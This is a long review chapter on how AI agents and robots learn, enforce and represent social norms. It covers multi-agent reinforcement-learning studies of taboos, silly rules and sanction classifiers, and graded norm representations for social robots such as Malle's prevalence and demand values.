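Some recent theory avoids the problem by studying norms that people follow without enforcement. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) builds on work by Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay. In this theory, a norm prescribes what a player should do on seeing a given signal and describes what the opponent will do. The description resembles Bicchieri's empirical expectation, but the theory includes no counterpart to a normative expectation and no punishment.

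The main example is two drivers approaching a crossing. With one set of values from the paper, a driver's payoffs are:

| | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3 | 1 |
| **Go** | 3.5 | 0 |

Each driver sees a red or green light. Suppose both lights are red 40% of the time, only the first driver's is red 30% of the time, and only the second's is red the other 30%. A driver who sees green knows that the other has red and will stop, so going scores 3.5 points and stopping scores 3. For a driver who sees red, the probability that the other light is also red is 4/7. Stopping then averages 2.14 points and going averages 2.00, because the other driver may have a green light and go. Both drivers therefore do best to obey the lights as long as the other does, which makes this a *correlated equilibrium*. They average 2.55 points, compared with 2.33 if they choose at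 random in the best way available without lights.

Puelma Touzel then lets norms compete, with the share of players who follow a norm growing at a rate equal to the difference between its payoff and the population's average. When both lights are red half the time, players end up obeying them from most starting points. But when both are red only a fifth of the time, many starting points lead to the opposite norm of going on red and stopping on green.

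The theory can explain why drivers obey a signal when nobody is watching, as long as the signals make obeying worthwhile. If both lights were red more than half the time, a driver who saw red would do better to go. In Axelrod's game, signals alone cannot stop agents from cheating, because an agent that nobody punishes scores 3 points more by cheating, whatever the others do.

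## Simulated foragers that learn to obey and to punish

Axelrod's agents inherit their boldness and vengefulness, whereas reinforcement-learning agents have to learn by trial and error which acts others punish, how to avoid those acts, and how to punish. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind and several universities built small simulated worlds in which agents learn all of this while gathering food. The agents are tiny programs by today's standards, but few earlier models attempted to have agents learn both complying and punishing from experience.

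### Poisonous berries and a taboo

In 2022 Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a study of eight simulated agents that move around a two-dimensional world full of berries in 24 colours. Each agent sees only its surroundings, as a grid of coloured pixels, and can turn, step or fire a beam at a nearby agent. It gains 4 points for every berry it eats. Berries grow back quickly, so the agents don't compete for them.

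Pink berries are poisonous. One hundred steps after an agent eats one, other berries start to yield 1 point instead of 4. By then the agent has usually eaten many more berries, so it has trouble learning which one caused the drop. This is an example of the *credit assignment problem*, the difficulty of tracing a reward or loss back to the action that caused it.

A taboo can bring the loss forward. As soon as an agent eats a taboo berry, it changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see the change itself. The others gain by firing at an agent that has changed colour and lose by firing at anyone else:

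| Target | Points for the agent that fires | Points for the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten a taboo berry | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Has not | −20 | −35 | −55 |

After a hit, the violator's colour returns to normal. An agent gains at most 4 points by eating a taboo berry, so even without the poison it is better off not eating the berry once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11%. Firing earns points on average only if more than four in seven targets are violators.

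Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. The first had no taboos. The second had what they called the important rule, a taboo on the poisonous berry. The third added a taboo on one harmless berry, which they called a *silly rule*, meaning an enforced rule whose content does not materially affect anyone's welfare, like the rule that robots must turn in a circle before entering a lift. They trained 15 populations with one taboo and 15 with two, each made up of 12 agents. Each agent had its own neural network and began by acting at random.

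Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. Once they had learned, their groups earned more in total than groups without rules, even after subtracting losses from punishment. Each correct punishment reduces the group's total by 20 points, about as much as the poison reduces the total reward from seven berries.

The extra, silly taboo raised group earnings further, but only for part of training. The researchers divided training into ten periods. In the fourth, fifth and sixth, groups with two taboos earned significantly more than groups with one. The difference in the sixth period is not significant after correcting for the ten comparisons.

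### Why an extra taboo helped

The agents first learned to stop firing at others that had done nothing wrong. Then they got better at hitting violators, and the number of correct punishments rose. Finally, they learned to avoid the taboo berries, and punishments fell because there were fewer violators.

With two taboos, untrained agents broke more rules, so agents had more chances to practise punishing violators. They learned to punish sooner, and so learned to avoid the poisonous berries sooner. Late in training they ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with one taboo, although twice as many were available.

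This explanation depends on a difference between punishing and obeying. An agent that can chase and hit a violator can do so whichever rule the violator broke, but it has to learn which berry to avoid separately for each taboo.

To check what individual agents had learned, the researchers put copies of them alone in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with two taboos fired at a violator sooner than agents trained with one, and were slower to approach the poisonous berry. Among the populations with one taboo, those that punished more readily early in training later approached the poison much less (a correlation of −0.86). Among those with two taboos, the correlation was −0.46, which could be chance, but these populations all punished a lot and mostly avoided the poison, so there was little variation to correlate.

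Practice may be only part of the explanation, because a second taboo also makes random firing lose fewer points. Suppose the 24 colours are equally common and agents eat at random. After ten berries each, about 35% of agents will have broken a single taboo, while 58% will have broken at least one of two. An agent that fires at random then loses about 8 points per shot with one taboo but roughly breaks even with two. With two taboos, it would therefore have less reason to give up firing before it had learned to aim. The tests in the empty room can't separate this incentive from practice, since either would produce agents that fire readily at violators.

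Neither explanation requires the second rule to be silly, because a second useful taboo or a larger supply of poisonous berries would also produce more violators. A company that wanted its delivery robots to practise objecting to violations could stage some during training, and nobody would have to follow a pointless rule afterwards.

The experiment also has a more basic limit as a study of norms, because its taboo helps agents discover what is good for them without making them give anything up for others. Eating a pink berry harms only the eater, whereas cutting in line benefits the intruder and delays everyone behind. The experiment therefore leaves out much of what makes enforcement necessary in a queue.

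The agents also don't need to connect the rule they follow with the rule they enforce. An agent only has to recognise the changed colour to punish another, without knowing which berry the other ate. It can comply just by avoiding a berry after eating it was followed by a loss, even if it hasn't noticed that others avoid that berry too. If agents that ate pink berries stopped changing colour, the others would presumably not punish them.

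### Silly rules as evidence of enforcement

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield had already argued in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) that silly rules can help a group, but for a different reason. They thought such rules let members find out whether the others still enforce any rules.

Their example comes from ethnographers' work with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a grill, and they keep their arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village. If a machine learned arrow-making from the Awá and kept only the steps that make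 an arrow fly well, it would break rules that the Awá enforce.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule important if following it directly benefits someone else, and silly otherwise. By that definition, even the taboo on the poisonous berry would be silly, because only the eater suffers.

In their model, every member of a group is either a punisher or a non-punisher, and nobody knows how many of each there are. The program repeatedly pairs members at random and makes one the potential victim of an outsider and the other a bystander. The outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if not. Under a silly rule, the victim gains and loses nothing but still learns whether the bystander is a punisher. Members can leave the group for good and score 0 from then on. Leaving aside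 any points they lose by showing that they will punish, members gain by staying only if more than half of the others are punishers.

Silly rules add interactions to the model without displacing important ones. When 90% of interactions fall under silly rules, a member meets ten times as many bystanders as it otherwise would, at no extra risk. If 60% of members are punishers and someone judges the group by the majority of bystanders met so far, the judgment is wrong 40% of the time after one meeting, about 25% after 11, and about 2% after 101.

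To get this information, punishers give up a fraction of a point in each interaction to signal that they are ready to punish. In the same group, a punisher gains 0.1 points on average from each important interaction, since it is the victim half the time and victims average 0.2. If it loses 0.02 points to signalling in every interaction, it breaks even when one interaction in five is important, so it does better to leave when silly rules govern more than 80% of interactions.

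The researchers ran 1,000 simulated groups of 100 members for each combination of settings. Members always started with an estimate that 60% were punishers, but they could be confident or unsure about it. A confident member began as if it had already met 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, and an unsure one as if it had met 1.2 and 0.8. After meeting one non-punisher, the confident member lowers its estimate from 60% to 59%, and the unsure one lowers it to 40%. These were the effects of having many silly rules:

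| Actual share of punishers | Members' initial estimate | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Confident | Groups shrink and collapse more often, especially if signalling is expensive |
| 60% | Unsure | Groups keep more members, if signalling is cheap |
| 40% | Unsure | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

In the second case, about 75% of the groups with 90% silly rules survived all 250 timesteps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they lasted. The quicker collapse in the third case is an advantage, because members lose points on average by staying in such a group.

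The argument works only if the people who enforce silly rules also enforce important ones. The model guarantees this, because each agent punishes either every violation or none. Real people are less consistent. In the Athens metro, passengers objected to littering far less often than their reactions on the escalators would have suggested.

The benefits of silly rules are also temporary in both simulations. The rules help Köster's agents while they are learning to punish, and Hadfield-Menell's agents while they are unsure of one another. After that, the group gains little from enforcing them. Silly rules would be most useful in a group that newcomers keep joining, or one in which something regularly weakens members' confidence in each other.

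Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw two lessons for machines that learn rules by watching people. A machine should expect silly rules to vary a lot between places, and important ones to vary only for a reason. When it can't comply with every rule, it should give up the silly ones first. They also consider, but do not simulate, what would happen if many machines joined a human group and ignored its silly rules, as automated cars might on a motorway. People would have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce the rules, and on this theory they might trust one another less, even if the cars obeyed every important rule.

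### Learning what the group punishes

Köster's agents could recognise a violation by the colour change, so they did not have to work out what counted as one. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, dropped the fixed taboos and let agents learn from one another what to punish.

Whenever an agent has another in range, its decision to fire or hold back goes into a record that every agent can learn from. The researchers compare this to gossip, or to a shared database of drivers honking at each other. Each agent uses the record to train a *classifier*, a neural network that estimates whether the group would punish the agent in a given scene. A second network chooses the agent's actions, taking the classifier's estimate into account.

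Agents get their usual reward for eating, plus an adjustment whenever they fire:

- If the classifier's estimate is 0.5 or more, the agent gains a bonus, *α*.
- If the estimate is below 0.5, the agent loses a penalty, *β*, which was twice *α* in the main experiments.

An agent that doesn't fire gets no adjustment. The built-in bonus solves the problem that made the norm collapse in Axelrod's game, where agents that punished did worse than those that didn't.

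The record counts holding fire as approval, which seems a poor assumption given the silent queues in New York. Each round of training reduces the problem by giving punished and unpunished cases equal total weight, however rare punishment is, so the classifier flags whatever the group punishes more often than average. Suppose that half the agents in range are grey and half are red, and that others fire at 3% of the grey ones and 1% of the red. An ideal classifier trained this way would give grey agents an estimate of 60% and red ones 33%, although nearly all the grey ones were not fired at. A classifier like this could learn the littering rule in Athens from the 4% of passengers who object, because hardly anybody objects to people who walk past.

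The same feature turns small accidental differences into rules. If the first agents happen to fire slightly more often at grey agents, every agent soon earns a bonus for doing so.

The researchers tested the agents in two games. In the first, agents gather berries and can replant patches in red, green or blue. A colour grows faster the more patches it covers, so the agents do best if they all plant the same one. Half of them get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half get twice as much from green, and none get extra from blue. The agents also prefer eating to planting. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey after eating, so the others can see whether it has been planting and which colour. In the second game, apples grow only if agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other, and cleaning takes time away from eating.

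One hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes 10 points from it and removes it from the game for another 25.

Over 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game, the agents with classifiers agreed on a colour or a kind of pollution more often than otherwise identical agents without the bonus, and earned more in total. They fired about as often as the other agents in the berry game, and more often in the cleaning game, but they chose their targets differently. In the berry game, they fired more at agents that planted nothing, or planted the second most common colour, than at those that planted the dominant colour.

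Some populations settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred. This happened when agents planted blue early on by chance and punished those who planted nothing. The classifiers then learned to classify planting blue as approved, and the agents enforced it. Agents get a third less reward per berry on average from an all-blue field than from an all-red or all-green one. But if a colour's growth is proportional to its share of the patches, an all-blue field produces three times as many berries as an even mixture.

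So the blue rule was inferior but hardly harmful. Vinitsky and colleagues say that in other games their agents might settle only on harmful or unfair rules, but they don't demonstrate this. Their result supports part of Boyd and Richerson's claim that punishment can stabilise almost any rule, and no designer had chosen the rule in advance.

### Why the classifier had to stop learning

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped the classifiers from learning after a fixed point in training. When the classifiers were allowed to keep learning in the cleaning game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Agents may have learned to clean before they stopped firing at random, so the record came to include many punishments of agents that were doing their share. Or the classifiers may have lost the ability to recognise violations that no longer occurred,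 which let those violations return.

The second explanation resembles what Galan and Izquierdo found in long runs of Axelrod's game, where a successful norm removed the violations that had kept agents ready to punish. If that explanation is correct, a machine that learns only from recent sanctions could forget a rule because everyone obeys it. To avoid this, it would need to remember old sanctions or treat a lack of violations as a sign that the rule is working.

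Freezing the classifier prevents the forgetting but also prevents the agent from learning a new rule. In the café with the rearranged tables, a robot with a frozen classifier might still learn to avoid the new spot if people kept complaining, because the network that chooses its actions continues to learn. But it would keep objecting to other robots that stood in the old spot.

The researchers also tried hiding the public record, so that each agent learned only from the sanctions it observed itself. These groups still earned more than groups without classifiers, but less than groups with the full record. Making the bonus and the penalty equal lowered earnings slightly.

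### How much the designers supplied

Each simulation leaves a different part of the problem to the designers:

| | Köster and colleagues | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules are | The designers choose the taboos | Everyone knows them from the start | They grow out of early punishment |
| Why agents punish | They gain 15 points for each violator | Some members always do | They gain a bonus for agreeing with the classifier |
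| What agents learn | How to punish and which berries to avoid | Whether to stay in the group | What the group punishes, how to punish it and how to avoid it |

Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they gave agents a "hefty" reward for punishing and have not shown that punishment would evolve without it. Their result concerns how quickly agents learn to punish when they are rewarded for it.

The first sanctions in Vinitsky's simulation come largely from agents that are not following a rule. Untrained agents fire at random, and agents may also fire to keep a rival away from food. The record does not distinguish these shots from punishment. The researchers suggest that an early rule might be to fire at anyone who could compete for a berry in view. A community that starts this way gets its first rules from whichever agents happened to fire first. The researchers compare the beam to a car horn,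 which drivers use both to scold and to warn. People can usually tell from the context which is meant, but the simulated agents don't have that context.

A delivery robot would rarely face this problem, because the people around it would already have rules. It would instead have trouble learning those rules, because people's objections do not go into a shared record and most violations leave no visible mark on the violator. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier depends on a visible cue, and suggest that a version using short video clips could learn other kinds of rule.

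In these simulated worlds the same beam works on every violator, so the claim that skill at punishing carries over from rule to rule also needs testing elsewhere. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that informal rules about how to punish vary substantially between societies. The right way to punish can also depend on which rule was broken. A polite "excuse me" is enough for somebody blocking an escalator, but many passengers in Athens feared that a litterer would retaliate. A robot that learned to object in one setting might therefore be rude or useless in another.

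### What later researchers have done with these ideas

Later work has focused more on learning from sanctions than on the claim that silly rules help. In a research agenda published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell define *normative competence* as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviour, and adjust. Köster's agents can do all three in a sense, but their punishments are immediate and identical, which makes attribution much easier than it would be in a café.

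In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) had agents assume that everyone else follows a shared set of rules and infer those rules from what others do. In a similar two-dimensional world, these agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from sanctions. The designers still supplied a good deal, including the set of possible rules and a motive to obey whichever rules the agents inferred.

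Puelma Touzel restates Morsky and Akçay's 2019 theory of norms, using traffic signals as the example. One aim is to encourage researchers to combine simulations like Köster's and Vinitsky's with evolutionary game theory.

In some experiments with language-model agents, as in Köster's world, the designers decide what counts as a violation and the agents do the punishing. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* includes instructions for a separate language model that scores an agent's recent actions against the norms, giving 1 for a clear violation and 0 for none. This model plays much the same part as the colour change, but it can judge any rule that can be written down. *Reading the Room* repeats the argument that silly rules help to keep enforcement stable, but uses such rules to test whether a language model can learn a rule it is unlikely to have met in its training text.

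## A proposed robot norm with separate values for prevalence and demand

The simulated foragers learned which acts to avoid and which to punish, but they kept no list of rules that anybody could read. Malle and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a robot should keep one. It could then state its rules, notice when two of them conflict, and explain to a puzzled bystander why it broke one. Each entry would have five parts:

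- the type of norm: a *prescription* (do this), a *prohibition* (don't do this) or a *permission*
- the context
- the action
- an estimate of prevalence
- a graded value for demand

For a café, the robot might store "prescription; people waiting at the counter; join the end of the line; 95%; 0.9".

### One scale from forbidden to required

Most earlier attempts to formalise norms used *deontic logic*, which has separate symbols for "obligatory", "forbidden" and "permitted". A simple version is

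*C* → *D*(*A*),

where *C* is the context, *A* the action and *D* one of the three symbols. For example, if this is a library, then shouting is forbidden. The arrow causes trouble because in standard logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. At a swimming pool, the statement "if this is a library, then shouting is obligatory" therefore comes out true. Malle and colleagues suggest writing *D*(*A*, *C*), which relates the action directly to the context.

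*D* also becomes a number between 0 and 1. An action with a value of 0 is prohibited, one with 0.5 is optional and one with 1 is prescribed. Values in between express weaker demands. This makes the separate entry for the type of norm almost redundant, since a value well below 0.5 already indicates a prohibition.

The type of norm still matters when the robot plans. A prescription gives the robot a goal, and the demand value sets that goal's priority. A prohibition makes it drop any goal it could reach only by doing what is prohibited. A permission does not change its existing goals.

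### How people grade demand

A graded scale is only useful to a robot if people grade demands in similar ways. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle tested whether English speakers agree on the order of terms such as "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden". Online participants ranked the terms by strength, rated them on a numerical scale, or did both. In the last two studies, participants imagined joining a new community and guessed from each term how much the community's members cared.

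The table gives the average correlation between one person's answers and the whole group's, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Study | Task | Prescriptions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rank 23 terms | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 2 | Rate 10 to 13 terms | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Rate 12 or 13 terms | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Rank and rate 8 terms | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.83 |

Malle also gives higher figures, up to 0.88, which exclude people whose ordering ran against the group's. Excluding them is bound to raise agreement, so the figures in the table are safer. Those are still respectable compared with the corresponding correlations when people judged how good or bad acts were, which were 0.68 for good acts and 0.72 for bad ones.

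From the fourth study Malle chose five terms of each type that people clearly told apart. Participants rated them from 1 to 11. To get a value of *D* from a rating, one can subtract 1 and divide by 20, then add the result to 0.5 for a prescription or subtract it from 0.5 for a prohibition:

| Prescription | Rating | *D* | Prohibition | Rating | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested | 5.36 | 0.72 | Frowned upon | 4.25 | 0.34 |
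| Encouraged | 6.31 | 0.77 | Objectionable | 5.89 | 0.26 |
| Called for | 7.31 | 0.82 | Unacceptable | 7.31 | 0.18 |
| Expected | 8.87 | 0.89 | Barred | 9.47 | 0.08 |
| Required | 10.30 | 0.97 | Forbidden | 10.58 | 0.02 |

The conversion is only an illustration. Malle does not know whether equal steps in the ratings correspond to equal steps in strength, and it seems odd that a mere suggestion gets a value of 0.72.

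A robot could use such a table to interpret what people tell it, though it should ask more than one person. Malle measured how well one randomly chosen person's answers stand in for another's, and the lowest figure in the fourth study was 0.54. At that level, the average of five people's answers would have a reliability of about 0.85.

But the participants judged the words without applying them to any action. They agreed that "barred" is stronger than "objectionable", but they might still disagree about whether cutting in line is barred or merely objectionable. Malle also leaves open whether a word keeps its strength when people apply it to different acts.

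### Rules that come to mind in one place

The robot also has to know which rules apply where it is. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (*Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, 2021) showed 119 people pictures of everyday scenes, including a library, a beach, a restaurant and a public toilet. Each person saw four of the eight scenes and had a minute per scene to type what one is supposed, allowed or not allowed to do there.

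The researchers took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 87.5% came up in only one scene, compared with 48.8% of the 80 prohibitions. People also listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene, about five compared with more than six, and agreed less about the prohibitions.

The researchers suggest that a scene brings to mind what to do in it, whereas people think of a prohibition only when they consider doing the prohibited thing. Some beaches permit nudity, so visitors may need to know whether the one they are visiting does. Nobody benefits from thinking of the rule against murder on arrival, because it applies at every beach.

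In a second study, other people saw the same scenes with 14 actions each and judged whether each action was, for instance, something one should do there. Half the actions came from the answers for that scene and half from other scenes. Participants accepted 95% of the local prescriptions, about a quarter of a second faster than they accepted those from other scenes. They accepted 83% of the local prohibitions, but were no faster to accept these than prohibitions from other scenes.

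They also accepted 51% of the prescriptions from other scenes. The 87.5% therefore measures how often a rule comes to mind in only one place, and many of these rules apply more widely. The scenes were also very different, and two restaurants would presumably have shared more rules than a cave and a boardroom. Malle, Austerweil and colleagues acknowledge both points.

The results suggest that a robot should load the prescriptions for a room when it enters and look up a prohibition only when a plan might break it. This would ease a problem Malle and colleagues raised in 2019, that comparing every possible plan with every norm would soon require too much computation. They also doubted that a robot could recognise a context from who is present, what roles they have and what they are doing. Models that describe pictures in words have since made this much easier.

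None of these experiments measured prevalence as Malle and colleagues define it. In 2019 they reported "prevalence rates" from 21% to 94% for the eight most common rules, but these were the percentages of people who mentioned each rule, not of people who followed it. Nearly everyone might say that one should be quiet in a library, including people who talk there.

### Four kinds of evidence

Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence from which people learn norms and a robot might too.

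*Instruction* is the most direct source of information. "Everybody here is making a donation" gives information about prevalence, and "a donation is required" gives information about demand. But signs are rare, spoken instructions may be rarer, and both leave a lot out. For example, an instruction to be quiet in a patient's room doesn't specify whether the robot may answer the patient's questions.

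*Behaviour* mostly reveals prescriptions. A visitor to a cafeteria can see whether people clear their own trays. Malle and colleagues also take uniformity as a sign of a norm. At the beach, for example, people stand in line for ice cream in much the same way, which suggests a norm, but they eat it in different ways. Uniformity is a fallible sign, because people also walk upright in much the same way without a norm requiring it.

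A robot can learn little about prohibitions from watching behaviour, because people who obey them usually do nothing observable. After a month in a care home, a robot may have seen nobody enter the medicine store without permission and nobody sing in the lift. Both counts are zero, as are the counts for thousands of other things that nobody happened to do, so the robot has no reason to think that one is forbidden and the other merely unusual.

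*Consequences* can help to separate a norm from a preference. Waiting in line and carrying an empty bottle through a station are both a nuisance to the person doing them, which suggests a norm rather than a preference. A rare act that harms somebody else, such as taking another person's ice cream, suggests a prohibition. To use this evidence, a robot has to work out what people want and compare what they did with what they could have done. According to Malle and colleagues, no algorithm did this in 2019.

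*Approval and disapproval* are the best evidence of a prohibition, and the strength of the reaction indicates how much people care. Praise is less useful, since people are rarely praised for ordinary compliance such as standing in line. Malle and colleagues conclude that a robot would have difficulty learning prescriptions from people's reactions. This seems too strong, because people also object to omissions. For example, someone will probably object if a visitor walks past the reception desk without signing in.

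A robot would have few chances to observe disapproval where people behave well. Suppose 1,000 people a day have the chance to break a rule, and one violation in five draws an objection, roughly the rate on the Athens escalators. If 30% of people break the rule, the robot could hear 60 objections a day. If only one person in 1,000 breaks it, the robot would hear one objection every five days, or one every 25 days at the objection rate for littering in Athens. Yet Malle and colleagues would most like a robot to learn in a well-behaved community, and they don't want it to learn by breaking rules among real people.

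Malle and colleagues therefore recommend that engineers supply a starting set of norms, with initial values for prevalence and demand, and that the robot revise them as it watches people and asks for advice. Some people would try to teach it bad norms, as some do with children, and the proposal relies on the rest of the community to correct the damage.

### Two norms in a care-home corridor

When every available action breaks some norm, the robot is supposed to break the one with the weakest demand. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, sketched how a nurse's robot assistant might do this. The robot receives a penalty for each norm it breaks but no reward for complying, because it could otherwise collect endless reward for all the prohibitions it is not breaking.

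Suppose the robot is carrying medicine along a care-home corridor at night and comes up behind a resident with a walking frame. People *expect* the robot to announce itself before it passes somebody from behind, but they *frown upon* speaking aloud in the corridor at night. If the penalty for breaking a norm is twice the distance of *D* from 0.5, it ranges from 0 for an optional action to 1 for the strongest demand. Using Malle's ratings, the penalty is 0.79 for passing in silence and 0.33 for speaking, so the robot should speak. If somebody nearby is seriously ill and the staff have forbidden all noise, the penalty for speaking rises to 0.96, and the robot should pass in silence.

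The robot could also wait behind the resident. Malle, Rosen and colleagues treat efficiency as one more norm, and in their example "Be efficient" has a strength of 0.3. Waiting then has a slightly lower penalty than speaking, 0.30 compared with 0.33. But the 95% confidence interval for "frowned upon" extends low enough that the penalty for speaking could be 0.29, which would reverse the choice. Demand values are therefore too imprecise to settle a conflict between norms of similar strength, though they can settle one between a strong norm and a weak one.

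How long a violation lasts may also matter. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) developed a method for when the outcomes of actions are uncertain, and demonstrated it with a simulated vacuum cleaner. They express norms in a logic that can refer to time, and the penalty for a violation increases with the strength of the norm and the length of the violation. If the care robot's penalty were 0.3 for every ten seconds of delay, waiting 20 seconds would bring a penalty of 0.6, and it would do better to speak.

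A more serious drawback of adding up penalties is that a robot would do something forbidden to avoid three minor breaches. Three breaches of a rule against something people frown upon carry a total penalty of 0.98, while one breach of a rule against something forbidden carries a penalty of 0.96. A designer could prevent this by spacing the penalties further apart, but Malle's ratings don't show how far. Malle, Rosen and colleagues suggest that a robot may need a fixed threshold at which it must consult a supervisor before it trades one norm against another.

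Some conflicts disappear once the robot learns an exception. For example, the staff might tell it to announce itself softly at night. It could then store "in the corridor, at night, behind a resident" as a separate context with its own rule, and would no longer have to weigh conflicting norms there.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues include prevalence in their definition of a norm, but their robot plans with entries that contain only a context, an action and a demand value. If nearly all the night staff pass residents in silence, regardless of what they say people should do, the robot will still speak, and it may startle somebody who has never heard a voice there at night.

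In the 2019 proposal, prevalence affects the robot's choices indirectly, as evidence of demand. Malle and colleagues suggest that, as a first approximation, demand is a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as how serious the consequences of a violation are. This formula is reasonable when the robot knows little else. But if the robot kept using it after people had told it what they demand, every speeding car it saw would lower its estimate of how strongly people demand that drivers keep to the speed limit.

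### Prevalence as the width of an interval

Malle and colleagues also mention a format that represents prevalence as uncertainty about demand. The robot stores an interval around its demand value, presumably narrow if nearly everybody follows the rule and wide if many people don't. This format seems unable to represent a rule that people strongly demand but widely break.

They give no formula for the width, so suppose it equals the share of people who break the rule. On free-flowing British roads with a 30 mph limit, 43% of cars exceed it. If people *expect* each other to keep to the limit, *D* is 0.89, and the interval should run from 0.68 to 1.11. The scale stops at 1. An interval centred on *D* fits only if half its width is at most 1 − *D*. With prevalence *p*, the width is 1 − *p*, so for a prescription

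*p* ≥ 2*D* − 1.

A rule must therefore have a prevalence of at least 79% if people expect others to follow it, and at least 93% if they require others to follow it. Cutting the interval off at 1 does not solve the problem, because the interval for the speed limit would then run from 0.68 to 1, and a robot that used the midpoint, 0.84, would interpret the limit as little more than "called for".

A designer could avoid the overflow by making all the intervals much narrower, but the width would still have to represent too many things at once. In *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017) had already used width to represent how much evidence a robot has. In their library example, the claim that talking is forbidden has an interval from 0.3 to 0.6. On the theory of evidence they use, this means that 0.3 of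 the weight of evidence supports the claim, 0.4 counts against it, and the remaining 0.3 is undecided.

An interval of this kind narrows as uncertainty falls, but prevalence need not change. After timing 1,000 cars, a robot would know the share that keeps to the speed limit to within about three percentage points, so it would have almost no uncertainty left even though 43% of the cars would still be speeding.

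Sarathy and colleagues also count behaviour as endorsement. A student who reads in the library endorses the rule that one may read there. By the same reasoning, somebody who eats beside a "no food" sign endorses eating there. The robot can give the sign more weight than the eater, but it still merges what people do and what they demand into a single interval.

Intervals are still useful for showing disagreement. Suppose half the residents of a care home expect the robot to call them by their first names and the other half find this unacceptable. The average value of *D* is 0.54, so a robot that stored only the average would treat first names as optional and offend some residents whether or not it used them. A robot that stored an interval from 0.18 to 0.89 could recognise the disagreement and ask each resident.

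The 2020 version by Malle, Rosen and colleagues avoids the difficulty by storing separate values for prevalence and demand, each with an optional interval. For the speed limit, a robot could store a demand of 0.89, plus or minus 0.05, and a prevalence of 57%, plus or minus three percentage points. These entries would show that both estimates have little uncertainty and that they differ.

### Institutions and fuzzy rules

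Other researchers have put explicit norms into working robots without assigning values for prevalence or demand. In *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018) group norms into *institutions*, an approach that is part of a line of research called institutional robotics. An institution consists of roles, actions, objects, and norms that connect them. Football, for example, has goalkeepers, defending, a ball, and a rule that a goalkeeper must defend the goal. Before a game, the designer assigns each role to a person or robot and each object to a physical thing, so two trees can count as goalposts.

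The researchers tried this with a chasing game. A runner had to visit letters marked on the floor and say a word beginning with each, while a catcher followed. Two robots played first. To let a child take over as the runner, the researchers only had to reassign the role, without changing any norms.

Roles solve a problem that Malle and colleagues had noticed in programs that learn by observation. A program that observes a classroom without information about roles will classify the teacher as repeatedly breaking the pupils' rules. But in Tomic's system, a plan is acceptable only if it satisfies every norm. In the care-home corridor, a robot that was not allowed to wait would have no acceptable plan and no basis for choosing the smaller violation. Tomic and colleagues also left for later work what a robot should do when two institutions apply at once, such as a game and the school in which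 children play it.

*SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) also uses numbers between 0 and 1, but they measure how well a word fits the situation, not how strongly anybody insists on a rule. The system relies on *fuzzy logic*, in which a description can be partly true. A distance of two metres might count as "low" to a degree of 0.8 and as "medium" to a degree of 0.2. The robot uses such values to judge whether a conversation is personal or social and then adjusts its voice. Programmers write the obligations and prohibitions by hand, without grades, and in the tested version they also fixed the order of priority in advance, with greeting somebody at the top.

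In the experiment, 25 adults each talked to a small humanoid robot twice, once with the norms switched on and once with an ordinary chatbot in control. They found the robot with norms more enjoyable and trusted it more. But that robot also started conversations and asked questions, so participants may have been responding more to its liveliness than to the norms.

SONAR can also adapt to a new society, though the researchers tested this only in simulation. For instance, the robot records how far apart people stand when they talk and adjusts its definition of a "medium" distance to the average and spread of those distances. It therefore learns what people usually do. If they stand about 1.2 metres apart, the robot will too, but it won't have learned whether they would mind if it came closer.

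The three designs compare as follows:

| | What it stores about common behaviour | What it stores about demand | What it does when norms conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malle, Rosen and colleagues | Prevalence | A graded value | Chooses the smallest penalty |
| Tomic and colleagues | Nothing | "Must" or "must not" | Finds no acceptable plan |
| Dell’Anna and Jamshidnejad | Typical values, such as distances | Obligation or prohibition | Follows a fixed order |

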